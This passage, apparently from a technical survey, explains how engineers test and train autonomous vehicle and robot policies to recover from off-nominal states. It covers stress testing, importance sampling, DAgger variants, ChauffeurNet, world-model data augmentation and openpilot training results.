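The trials also have to be independent. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic, repeating the same start produces the same run, so 300 repetitions count as one trial. Varying the stretch of road, the weather and the car's load gives different trials. The result applies only to the mixture of states in the test. If 300 trials cover Kieto's 30 starting positions equally, each position gets ten, and ten recoveries out of ten support a claim of a recovery rate of at least only about 74% for that position. Showing a rate of at least 99% for each position separately would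 take 8,970 trials, or about 15 hours of simulated driving.

### Searching for rare failures

Trials from listed states do not show which failures are missing from the list. Adaptive stress testing searches for them. Lee and Mengshoel (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe it as a way to find the most likely path to a failure in simulation. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, controls the environment, for example the movements of other vehicles. At each step the simulator returns the probability of what the environment just did and whether a failure has occurred. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

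maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E,

where s₀ to sₜ are the states, a₀ to aₜ are the environment's actions, and E is the set of failure states. The reward also includes a penalty for runs that end without a failure, as *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) explains. Suppose one extreme gust would push the car into a wall, but occurs once in a million runs, while three mild gusts in a row would do the same and occur once in a thousand. The search favours the three mild gusts, which are the more urgent problem. To aim it at recovery, an engineer can start each run in an off-nominal state and define E as running out of time without getting back.

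Adaptive stress testing does not need access to the internals of the system it tests. Lee and Mengshoel used it to find near mid-air collisions that a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system failed to prevent. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) used it to find more failures, and more likely ones, than their baseline methods found. Lee and Mengshoel's differential version looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. After an engineer retrains a policy, this version could reveal situations from which the old policy recovered but the new one does not.

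However, the search often finds failures that are of little use to the engineer. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that it tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and the same types repeatedly. They increased the variety by building knowledge of driving into the search. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, also criticise reinforcement-learning searches for exploiting known failures and covering the rest poorly. When a search stops finding new failures, that is therefore weak evidence that none remain.

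### From finding failures to estimating their rate

Importance sampling makes rare events common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Each run x gets the weight

W(x) = P(x) / q(x),

where P(x) is its probability in ordinary driving and q(x) its probability in the altered simulator. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs.

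Suppose a gust pushes the car out of its lane in 1 episode in 1,000, and the altered simulator produces the gust in half of all episodes. Each episode with a gust then has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 episodes there are about 500 gusts, and a policy that recovers from 30% of them fails about 350 times. The estimated failure rate is 350 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0007, which matches the rate in ordinary driving. The same episodes also give the conditional recovery rate, which is one minus the ratio of the total weight of unrecovered episodes to the total weight of all episodes that went off-nominal.

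The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if the altered simulator can produce every run that could end in failure. If potholes cause crashes but q never includes one, reweighting cannot correct for the missing crashes.

Long runs cause a different problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at all its steps. If each of 100 steps is 10% more likely in ordinary driving than in the altered simulator, the weight is about 14,000. A few such runs can dominate the estimate. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), a preprint by Liu and Feng, gives this as the reason most tests based on importance sampling cover only short scenes with few other road users.

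A neural network could learn which changes to make, but it needs rare events to learn from. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) defines the curse of rarity as the difficulty that arises when safety-critical events are so rare, in an environment with so many variables, that most data contain very little information about them. Suppose a share 10⁻ʳ of the samples is safety-critical and the others contribute nothing on average to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network. The paper's theorem shows that the variance of a gradient computed from all samples is then at least 10ʳ times that of one computed from the critical samples alone, or at least a million times if one sample in a million is critical. The theorem also assumes that the size of a sample's contribution is unrelated to whether it is critical, which Liu and Feng consider roughly true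 early in training.

The curse of rarity gets worse as a policy improves, because crashes become rarer and it takes more driving to measure safety. Liu and Feng put the death rate for human drivers at about one per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that a car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to demonstrate that it is at least as safe.

### Dense reinforcement learning

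*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) trains the surrounding traffic to test the car. Most of the time, the simulated vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a trained neural network sets the probability that a selected vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Because the vehicles drive normally at most steps, the ratio of probabilities is 1 at those steps, which limits the growth of the weights.

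To train that network, Feng and colleagues discard the states in which a crash is not imminent and connect the rest, so that the reward at the end of a run passes back only through critical states. In a preliminary task, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car and was rewarded for causing a crash. Discarding the uncritical states removed 99.3% of all steps. Training then raised the car's crash rate, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

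For the actual safety test, the network is rewarded for reducing the variance of the estimated crash rate, rather than for causing as many crashes as possible. Its training runs come from a fixed policy, because an earlier variant that learned from its own runs underestimated the crash rate.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the method needed about 91,000 tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while ordinary simulation needed 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. Ordinary simulation needed so many because crashes occurred at a rate of 1.58 in 10 million tests, and about 30 crashes are necessary for that accuracy at 90% confidence. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same accuracy after 156 and 117 tests and calculate that ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million on each track. Overall, they claim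 a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. These figures count only tests, not the computation used to train the traffic.

To check for bias, Feng and colleagues compared 234 million ordinary simulated tests with 3.15 million in the altered traffic. Before weighting, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the altered traffic. After weighting, the rates of each type of crash agreed within the precision of the comparison. That precision is modest because, at the ordinary crash rate, 234 million tests contain only about 37 crashes. The weighted results also reproduced the ordinary distribution of near misses, which matters for recovery because a near miss is often a successful recovery.

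Later work has concentrated on adapting the tests to each car. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends dense reinforcement learning to do this. *TeraSim* (2025), a traffic simulator that uses the same kind of altered traffic, can produce several unlikely events in sequence in one continuous run. This helps test recovery, because a second disturbance may arrive while the car is still dealing with the first. According to its developers, TeraSim also finds failures specific to the car under test that fixed lists of scenarios would miss.

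### What these tests miss

Every method here depends on someone's choice of what can go wrong. Kieto's starting positions don't include worn lane markings or late sensor data. Adaptive stress testing finds only failures that arise from actions the engineer lets the environment take. Feng and colleagues vary the movements of vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, note that recorded traffic often contains only typical behaviour, and propose filling the gaps with a model of how drivers make decisions.

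Simulators are likely to be least accurate in unusual states, because their builders have the least data to check them there. A simulator that reproduces lane driving well may be wrong about tyres on wet grass or a car that has just hit a kerb, and recovery tests put the car in such states. Liu and Feng warn that these inaccuracies can make a car look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Repeating a sample of the simulated trials on a test track shows how closely the simulated and real results agree. Feng and colleagues did this for the car's own motion and controls, although the other vehicles were still virtual.

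The test also loses its value if engineers train the policy on the test states. A policy that has practised starting 2 metres to the left may recover from that position but fail after a skid. Testing on unseen stretches of road doesn't prevent this if the policy has practised the same offsets, so the test set should include entire types of problem, such as delayed sensors, that never appear in training.

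Repeated testing makes a pass weaker evidence, even if nobody trains on the test states. A policy that recovers exactly 99% of the time passes the 299-trial test by luck about 5% of the time. If a team tests up to ten such versions on fresh trials and releases the first that passes, it has about a 40% chance of releasing one. The team can instead use one set of states to choose a version, then test that version once on another set.

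## Collecting corrections where the policy goes wrong

When a recovery test shows where a policy fails, the most direct remedy is to record what an expert would do in those states and add the recordings to the training data. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) finds the states by running the policy, so the policy's mistakes determine which states the expert labels. Ross and colleagues introduced it to make ε small in their uTε bound.

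### DAgger line by line

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any first policy, π̂₁.
2. In iteration i, form the mixture πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ, where π* is the expert. At each decision, the expert's action takes effect with probability βᵢ and the learned policy's action otherwise.
3. Run πᵢ for several rollouts of T decisions.
4. Have the expert label every state in these rollouts with the action it would choose there, regardless of which action took effect.
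5. Add the labelled states to D and keep everything from earlier iterations.
6. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on all of D by supervised learning, then return to step 2.
7. After N iterations, compare all the learned policies on validation data and return the best one.

With β₁ = 1, the expert drives throughout the first iteration, and the result is ordinary behavior cloning. In the second, the cloned policy steers, and the car drifts to the right. The expert labels each image with a left turn, but the car doesn't follow these labels and keeps drifting, so the expert also labels images from further out. The next policy trains on examples of steering back from all these positions.

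Step 7 is needed because the guarantee covers only one policy in the sequence, which may not be the last. Each iteration tests π̂ᵢ, which was trained on earlier rollouts, on the states of a new one. Ross and colleagues use a result from online learning, the study of predictors that keep updating as data arrives. If the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), always choosing the policy that best fits all past data does nearly as well on average as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Let ε_N be the loss of that best single policy. At least one of the N policies must be as good as their average, so its loss on the states it visits is close to ε_N.

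This argument is weaker in practice because it assumes a convex loss, and the training loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights. Gao and colleagues point out that the bound also depends on the loss achievable in the visited states, so it is of little use if no policy can fit the expert's labels there. The finite-data guarantee needs a number of iterations that grows with u²T², which is 40,000 for u = 2 and T = 100, ignoring constants. Ross and colleagues ran 20 iterations, so the case for DAgger rests mainly on their experimental results.

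The mixing parameter β keeps the early rollouts useful, because the first policies make many mistakes and can spend most of a rollout in states that later policies never visit. Ross and colleagues require only that the average of β over the iterations falls to zero. They either set β to 1 in the first iteration and 0 afterwards, or use βᵢ = pⁱ⁻¹ for some p below 1. Even a small β changes the rollouts considerably. With β = 0.1 and T = 100 decisions, only about 3 runs in 100,000 include no expert actions. In the analysis, rollouts are treated as representative of the learned policy only once β is below 1/T. For T = 100, that happens in the eighth iteration if p = 0.5, but in the 45th if p = 0.9.

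### A kart and a plumber

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. A human supplied the correct steering, and a linear controller learned to steer five times a second from the screen image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The track floats in space, so a kart that strays too far falls off, and the game puts it back in the centre. Each of the 20 iterations added one lap of data, about 1,000 points.

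Adding more expert laps did not reduce the cloned policy's falls, because the laps were all very similar and had few examples of recovering from mistakes. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 iterations and never fell after 15. Fifteen laps is about 50 minutes of play, with five decisions a second. Both methods trained the same type of controller, so the improvement came from the choice of states to label.

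In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact consequences of each action, while the learned policy received only features of the screen image. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never showed what to do when Mario was already pressed against it. Further recordings had the same gap, and performance stopped improving. With DAgger, the expert labelled the states where the policy got stuck during its rollouts, and later policies learned to get free.

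With the best schedule, p = 0.5, Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 per stage, compared with 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first iteration. Ross and colleagues suggest that without the expert's help, the early rollouts contained too many near-identical images of Mario stuck in one place. The difference is small, and p = 0.5 was the best of nine values they tried, so this is weak evidence for letting the expert keep acting after the first iteration. With p = 0.9, the expert still chose about 14% of the actions in the twentieth iteration, and learning was much slower. Even the best policy covered only about 70% of an average stage, though an ordinary human player would find the stages fairly easy.

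DAgger helped less in a third test, which involved reading handwritten words one letter at a time. It raised character accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. Only a small part of the policy's input, the previous letter, depended on its earlier predictions, so there was less covariate shift to correct.

### Human experts and real vehicles

DAgger is harder to use with a human expert and a real vehicle than in a game with a planning program as the expert. The first problem is that letting a half-trained policy drive a real vehicle is dangerous, while falling off a track in a game does no harm. Human experts also get tired.

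People also label poorly when they aren't in control. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains that drivers rely on feedback from the vehicle. If β is zero, turning the wheel has no effect, so the driver cannot tell whether a turn was too sharp. If β is above zero, control switches at random between the driver and the policy, which feels like a delay in the steering. Drivers often respond by overcorrecting, and the policy learns the overcorrection. Switching between two controllers can also cause instability even when each is stable on its own. A larger β gives the driver more control but moves the method back towards cloning, and Kelly and colleagues doubt that a good compromise always exists.

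The third difficulty is the amount of labeling. DAgger needs a label for every state, and an hour of driving at 30 images a second contains 108,000 images. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write that such constant labeling soon exhausts a human operator.

### SafeDAgger: a learned check decides

Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger adds a second network that predicts, without consulting the expert, whether the policy's steering is too far from the expert's. A state counts as unsafe if the squared difference in steering exceeds a threshold τ. Zhang and Cho set τ = 0.0025, a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. During data collection, the policy drives while the network predicts a safe state, and the expert drives otherwise. Only the unsafe states go into the dataset. According to *DropoutDAgger* (2017), DAgger's random switching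 ignores how similar the policy's and expert's actions are.

SafeDAgger was tested in a racing simulator with 40 other cars on each training track. The expert was a program with access to the exact positions of the cars. Over three iterations, SafeDAgger and DAgger each added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 labelled images. SafeDAgger's came from the difficult states that the check had flagged, while DAgger's were drawn at random from up to 390,000 images per iteration. With the same number of labels, SafeDAgger's policy improved much faster, and after the third iteration it drove the three unseen test tracks without a fault.

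Even the original cloned policy drove perfectly if the check stayed on during the test and could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic.

The check measures disagreement, which is only loosely related to danger. A steering difference of 0.05 may be harmless on a wide, empty road but serious beside a wall, and the check ignores braking. In the first iteration, the check is also trained only on states the expert reached, so it may be unreliable in the unfamiliar states where it matters most. Zhang and Cho argue that the check has an easier task than the driving policy, because it may only have to tell a crowded road from an empty one. ThriftyDAgger, a method covered in the survey by Gao and colleagues, measures risk more directly. It requests help if several copies of the policy disagree or if the estimated probability of completing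 the task is low.

The program in the simulator could also take over instantly. A person needs some warning, so Zhang and Cho trained one version of the check to predict the deviation one second in advance, and saw a similar trend.

### HG-DAgger: the human decides

In HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, a person watches the policy drive and takes over when the situation looks unsafe. The person has sole control until the vehicle is safe again, then manually returns control to the policy. Only the person's actions during these takeovers go into the dataset, so every label comes from someone who can feel how the vehicle responds.

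Kelly and colleagues tested policies on weaving through parked cars on a two-lane road. All the policies started from 10,000 labels of ordinary driving and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose policies became unstable in the later rounds as the human had less and less control. The researchers suspect that the labels had become worse.

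Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car, with virtual obstacles and a safety driver. The cloned policy had 1 collision and left the road 6 times, DAgger's had 1 of each, and HG-DAgger's had none. The rates for the first two policies correspond to about a kilometre of driving each, which is too little to show that a policy with no events is safer than a policy with one. They treat the result only as a reason for further tests.

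The takeovers also show where the human thinks the policy can't handle the situation. The policy in HG-DAgger is a group of networks, and Kelly and colleagues call the spread of their outputs "doubt". They recorded the doubt at each takeover and set a threshold by averaging the last quarter of the values. Then they started the finished policy from similar positions with doubt above and below the threshold. Above it, the policy collided 7.5 times per kilometre, compared with 0.6 below it, and left the road about 20 times as often. In that simulation, doubt was a good predictor of how well the policy coped with unfamiliar starts.

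HG-DAgger needs a person who can spot trouble and react in time, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out some applications. It also gives no labels for the moments before the takeover. If a driver takes over only after the car has drifted a metre, the dataset shows how to return from one metre but not from 30 centimetres.

### Returning and retrying with robot arms

In driving, steering back to the lane usually also moves the car along its route. For a robot arm, returning to an earlier state and making progress on the task can require different movements. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore collects two kinds of segment. A recovery segment returns the robot to a state like those it passed through earlier in successful demonstrations, for example by pulling a hanger back out of a shirt collar. A correction segment completes the current step, such as inserting the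 hanger properly.

The operators follow two rules. When failure looks imminent, they take over and recover before correcting. They also end the run after the correction, because later steps would start from states that the human had partly created. Without the first rule, operators mostly pushed the task forward. In the simulated task, their data contained 3 to 10 correction frames for each recovery frame, compared with 1 or 2 under the rule. Ordinary demonstrations contain even less recovery. In a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset, 3.68% of episodes included a recovery and 16.58% included a correction.

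Hu and colleagues argue that recovery is easier to learn than success. A shirt can lie on the table in many acceptable ways, but only a few movements get the hanger into the collar. A robot that can reliably reset also gets more attempts. If it succeeds in 60% of attempts and gets back to a good starting position after 90% of its failures, it has an 89% chance of succeeding within three attempts. If it gets back after only 30% of failures, that chance falls to 68%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but a badly placed shirt may make every attempt fail for the same reason.

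Hu and colleagues ran 60 trials for each of three real tasks: hanging a shirt, sealing a container lid and packing a takeout box. On the shirt, the RaC policy succeeded in 78.3% of trials after 5 hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% with an estimated 89 hours. RaC's 95% confidence interval is roughly 66% to 87%, so the two success rates are indistinguishable, and the comparison is about the amount of data. That comparison is rough, because the robots differed and the 89 hours assume one minute per demonstration. On their own robots, Hu and colleagues needed at most half as much data as with full demonstrations alone. RaC also consistently beat an HG-DAgger baseline.

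They also found that policies from later training rounds made more recoveries in their successful runs and had higher success rates. Because both rise with training, the correlation doesn't prove that the extra recoveries caused the extra successes, although the three-attempt calculation gives a reason to expect that they did.

### A rule for when a rollout has derailed

*InfraVLA* (Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues, 2026) uses a distance rule to detect when a policy has gone wrong, instead of having a human supervisor judge by eye. The robot navigates a simulated warehouse using its own camera and four ceiling cameras, and a path-planning program acts as the supervisor. The researchers start the trained policy near a point where the right route depends on what the ceiling cameras show, such as a blocked aisle, and compare its path with a recorded demonstration.

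The rollout derails at t_off, the first step at which the robot is more than 0.5 metres from the demonstrated path. The program then finds t_on, the last step before t_off at which the robot was within 0.05 metres of the path. The supervisor takes over at a random step between t_on and t_off and drives until the robot is within 0.05 metres of the path again. Only this return goes into the dataset.

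Suppose the distances from the demonstrated path at six successive steps are 0.02, 0.04, 0.11, 0.23, 0.38 and 0.55 metres. Then t_on is the second step and t_off the sixth. Because the takeover point is random, the dataset includes returns to the path from small deviations as well as large ones, which partly makes up for the small deviations that late human takeovers miss. However, the rule needs a demonstrated path, and it would treat an equally good alternative route as a derailment.

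In one task, the robot had to reach a goal at the other end of the warehouse, with forklifts blocking up to two aisles. Vierling and colleagues continued training the first-stage policy in different ways and tested each result in 72 scenarios:

| Further training | Goal reached | Same aisles as the planner's route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 44.4% |
| More data from decision points, no recoveries | 75.0% | 52.8% |
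| With 6 recoveries | 100% | 91.7% |
| With 12 recoveries | 100% | 93.1% |
| With 24 recoveries | 100% | 95.8% |
| With 48 recoveries | 100% | 94.4% |

Six recoveries were enough because they removed a misleading cue. In the planner's demonstrations, every crossing to another aisle began with the same slight turn, so the policy had learned to cross whenever it was slightly turned, whatever the ceiling cameras showed. The recoveries included slight turns that did not lead to a crossing. A policy with many unrelated weaknesses would probably need far more data.

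The improvement extended to unfamiliar situations. Vierling and colleagues trained a separate policy without two of the nine patterns of blocked aisles. After the policy was trained on recoveries from only the other seven, its success on the two omitted patterns rose from 33.3% to 88.9%. That test had only 18 scenarios, and each result in the paper comes from a single training run.

They did not run this stage on their real robot, a four-legged machine in a small lab area. The robot failed mostly by making wrong choices at the start, so there were few derailments to collect. They tried recoveries from staged starting points instead, which made performance worse. This supports Hu and colleagues' argument that failures a person invents may not resemble those a policy produces.

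### When to stop collecting

A common rule is to stop collecting corrections when validation error stops improving. The validation data has to include states that the policy reached, because error measured only on the expert's own driving has the weakness of any open-loop score. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) describes a closed-loop alternative, repeating collection until the policy causes no more unsafe or near-collision situations. Even then, a hundred runs without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence.

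Corrections also take longer to collect as the policy improves. In the last round of HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues collected fewer labels than planned because the policy needed little help. If a policy needs help once in 100 one-minute runs, then 50 corrections take about 83 hours of supervision. Starting runs near known trouble spots, as Vierling and colleagues do, saves much of this time but misses trouble elsewhere.

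A falling number of takeovers doesn't reliably show that training is complete. The supervisor may have become less attentive, and some takeovers interrupt a recovery that the policy would have managed alone. It's better to test each new version from a fixed set of off-nominal states and plot the recovery rate against the number of corrections. In the InfraVLA task, the curve is already flat after six corrections, since the last four rows of the table differ by at most 3 scenarios out of 72. The final version also needs a test without takeovers, because the last corrections came from the previous version's mistakes.

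### States that no expert can demonstrate

Corrections do not help in states where recovery is impossible, such as a skid that no driver could control. DAgger without mixing collects many labels in such states if an early policy fails quickly and the rollout continues. Ending the rollout once recovery is impossible, or starting the correction earlier, avoids this. If a useful action is still possible, such as braking to reduce the force of a crash, the expert can demonstrate that instead.

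Other states are recoverable but too dangerous to create, such as a car drifting towards a real pedestrian. Corrections for these states can be collected with virtual obstacles, as Kelly and colleagues did, or in a simulator with a planning program as the expert. Another option is to shift recorded data off course, which avoids running the policy. A planning program can also handle states that change too fast for a person, provided the simulator is accurate in those states.

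Corrections are hardest to collect when the expert uses information that the policy lacks, like the driver who remembers a hidden cyclist. Suppose mud covers a car's camera. The policy should slow down and stop, but a human who can see the road through the windscreen will keep driving and has no reason to stop. The expert therefore has to act on what the policy can observe, for example by driving from the car's camera feed.

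## Creating recovery examples from recorded driving and robot data

Engineers can make recovery examples from recordings of good driving without running the policy. They shift the recorded car away from its path and train the policy to follow a path back. This method, called perturbation augmentation, needs no expert and creates no danger. However, engineers have to choose the size of the shift and the path back, and a poor choice can teach the policy something useless or harmful.

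Learned driving systems have used this idea almost from the start. ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau introduced in 1989, followed the road with a shallow neural network that received camera and laser range data. Pomerleau later added shifted copies of the camera images to its training data. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA also trained on images that showed the road from off-centre positions, and changed each image's steering label to lead back to the centre of the lane.

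### ChauffeurNet

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from the self-driving company Waymo, applied the idea to whole trajectories. The network was trained on about 60 days of human driving. Its input was a top-down map of 80 by 80 metres instead of camera images. A separate perception system located the other road users, and software drew them on the map as boxes. The map also showed the lanes, the traffic lights, the intended route and the car's own past positions. The network predicted the car's next ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart, and a controller turned them into steering and acceleration. Such a map is easy to redraw from a shifted position, so Bansal and colleagues could alter their recordings freely.

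They made each perturbed example as follows:

1. Take a recorded stretch of driving with the car's current position near the middle.
2. Move that position by a random distance of up to 0.5 metres along each axis, and turn the car by up to π/3 radians (60 degrees) in either direction.
3. Keep the start and end of the stretch, and fit a smooth path through the start, the moved position and the end.
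4. Discard the example if the path bends too sharply for a car.
5. Train on it with a tenth of the weight of a real example, so that the network doesn't learn to drive as if it were always off course.

In the new example, the car drifts away from the lane's centre and then returns to its recorded route. The network receives the drift as the car's past motion and has to predict the return.

Bansal and colleagues kept altered paths that hit another car or left the road. Human recordings contain no collisions, so these were the network's only examples of them. For each predicted position, they added two penalties to the training loss:

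collision loss = (1/WH) · Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

off-road loss = (1/WH) · Σ B(x, y) · (1 − Road(x, y))

The sums run over all pixels of a map W pixels wide and H pixels high. B(x, y) is the predicted probability that the car will cover a pixel, Obj is 1 where there is another road user, and Road is 1 on the road. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 50 pixels covered by a parked car, an area of 2 square metres at 20 centimetres per pixel. Those pixels add 45 to the first sum. Without perturbed examples, this loss would soon have no effect, because once the network closely predicts the driver's recorded path, the predicted car position never overlaps with anything.

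The penalties can conflict with imitation. If an altered path hits a parked car, the imitation loss rewards the network for copying it while the collision loss punishes it. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried switching off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, which they called imitation dropout. They compared five versions of the network in closed-loop simulation, with 20 scenarios for each situation:

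| Version | Returned to the lane after a departure | Passing a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | Never | Collided about half the time, sometimes got stuck |
| Perturbed examples added | At least half | Collided about half the time |
| Penalties added as well | At least half | Collided about half the time |
| Penalties, half the imitation weight | Always | Collided about half the time |
| Penalties and imitation dropout | Always | Collided in 10% |

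The network never recovered without perturbed examples, but training on them let it recover in at least the half of the scenarios with lower starting speeds. Twenty scenarios are enough to separate these results, although 20 recoveries out of 20 only support a true rate above 86%, with 95% confidence. The scenarios also tested the kind of deviation that the network had trained on, a car off centre and pointing the wrong way. In a third situation, with a slow car ahead, the version with imitation dropout sometimes tried to swerve around the car and grazed the edge of the road.

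Open-loop evaluation ranked the cloned network above the full version, even though the cloned network never returned to its lane. On 10,000 examples of ordinary expert driving, it predicted the driver's positions more accurately than the full version. On perturbed examples, it had larger errors than the network trained with such examples, so adding them to the test data would have exposed the problem.

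The full version also drove a real car and behaved as it had in simulation, but Bansal and colleagues judged that it could not yet fully compete with conventional motion planning.

### Generating the view from a shifted camera

Many driving policies now receive camera images directly. To make a recorded car appear in a different position, software has to generate what the camera would have recorded from there. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of doing this that were tried at comma.ai, which develops the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot.

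Reprojection estimates the distance to every point in the image, redraws the points from the shifted camera position and fills in the gaps. It works only for shifts of less than about 4 metres. It also treats the scene as static, so a nearby vehicle doesn't react if the simulated car swerves towards it. Lights at night look wrong because reprojection moves surfaces without recalculating how light falls on them.

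The other way uses a world model, a network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movement. Goff and colleagues trained one on up to 400,000 one-minute clips of driving. Their model also receives a one-second stretch from later in the recording, and the drive it generates has to end there. When the car is off course, the model therefore also predicts a path back, which supplies the correct action for training the policy. Goff and colleagues call this effect "recovery pressure" and report that it disappears without the later stretch. The later stretch serves the same purpose as the fixed end point in ChauffeurNet, but here the network generates the path to it.

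A test of the world model forced the car half a metre to the left or right over 25 steps, in 1,500 simulated drives. The generated images showed the car moving in the right direction, but not as far as commanded. When used for training, such images may show a smaller deviation than the simulator has recorded, which could distort how strongly a policy learns to correct.

During training, the policy drove in the simulator and received a label at every step, as in DAgger. Goff and colleagues then tested the policies in a different simulator, with small offsets at the start:

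| | Trained on recordings only | Trained with reprojection | Trained with the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled into a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open-loop trajectory error | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

As with ChauffeurNet, the policy with the best open-loop score drove worst. The two simulator-trained policies also ran in customers' cars, where drivers used them for about half of the distance travelled. Goff and colleagues report no comparable figure for the policy trained only on recordings, and drivers may keep assistance on for many reasons, so the field data are weak evidence about recovery.

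### Training openpilot in reconstructed scenes

Newer simulators reconstruct real streets from recordings and render the camera view wherever the car goes. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one of them, NVIDIA's AlpaSim, to continue training openpilot. The original policy keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but can't turn at junctions. They trained only 5% of its parameters, in two stages. The first used recordings of human driving, including about 70,000 recorded moments seen from up to 1 metre off the driver's path and with the heading off by a few degrees. In the second, the policy drove in AlpaSim, and a program with access to the map labelled the states it reached.

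The program's label is a path back to the line that the human driver kept within the lane. The path takes 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds, whichever is the shortest time that keeps the sideways acceleration at or below 4 metres per second squared. If the car is parallel to a straight lane, the peak acceleration is about 5.8d/T², where d is the offset and T the time. A 1.2-metre offset needs 1.7 metres per second squared over 2 seconds, so the program chooses 2 seconds. A 4-metre offset would need 5.8 over 2 seconds but 3.7 over 2.5, so it chooses 2.5. The program gives no path if none of the three times works, if the car is more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off, or if the path would pass an obstacle more closely than the human did.

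A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from its route. Otherwise, it scores up to 1 for progress. Over 433 test scenes, the average score rose from 0.377 for the original policy to 0.766 after the first stage and 0.907 after the second. Gao and colleagues also used these scenes to choose the training recipe, so the final score is probably somewhat too high. An earlier checkpoint came third on the hidden test of a public competition.

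Removing the labelled path-back examples from the final training lowered the score by 0.117. Removing the shifted recordings lowered it by 0.063, even though all the data from the policy's own driving remained. The shifted recordings therefore added a benefit that DAgger did not provide. Gao and colleagues suggest this may be because the shifts cover states around every recorded moment, while rollouts contain only the states an earlier policy reached, but they did not test this.

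### More recovery data without better turns

In *LaWanle*, the same group (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether further recovery data would help. They built a benchmark of 269 turns from three simulators and trained openpilot with almost the same recipe. On AlpaSim, the share of turns openpilot passed rose from 19% to 51% after training on recordings, and to 76% after training on its own driving. On the two simulators not used for closed-loop training, the share rose from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%.

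Recovery data seemed well suited to the remaining failures. The policy usually corrected errors on the approach to a junction, but inside it, heading errors of a few degrees grew until the car left the road. Gao and colleagues therefore pushed the car off its line on the approach and inside the junction, where they shifted it by up to 2 degrees in heading and 0.875 metres sideways. They labelled the path back to the line and trained the policy for another 12,000 steps, with these examples making up a quarter of each batch. They also trained a control policy for the same number of extra steps without new data.

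The policy learned to correct for artificial pushes, completing 23 of 27 AlpaSim turns that included one, compared with 14 for the control. On turns without a push, it did no better than the control in any of the three simulators, and in HUGSIM its pass rate was 17 percentage points lower (95% interval 6 to 27 points).

In another version of the experiment, Gao and colleagues added errors to the navigation route, but none of the recovery-trained policies was measurably better than a control trained for as long without new data. Two policies trained with the route errors had pass rates 8 and 9 points higher on turns in the Odyssey simulator than the policies they had started from. But the longer control's pass rate on those turns was also 9 points higher than that of a control trained for half as many steps. The longer control exists for only one of the three training runs, so a small benefit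 from the route errors remains possible.

This null result came from adding recovery data to a policy that had already trained on shifted recordings and on corrections of its own driving, so it doesn't contradict the *Lao Siji* results, in which removing either kind of data hurt performance. A high recovery rate after artificial pushes is therefore weak evidence that a policy will recover from its own errors, and the gain also has to appear in ordinary closed-loop driving.

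### Noise during a robot demonstration

One way to record recoveries for robot arms is to add random noise to the expert's commands during a demonstration, as in DART, a 2017 method by Michael Laskey and colleagues. The expert, who can be a person or a program, keeps correcting the small errors the noise causes, so the recordings contain both errors and corrections, and the half-trained policy never controls the arm.

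The noise should resemble the errors that the trained policy will make. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, set out DART's rule:

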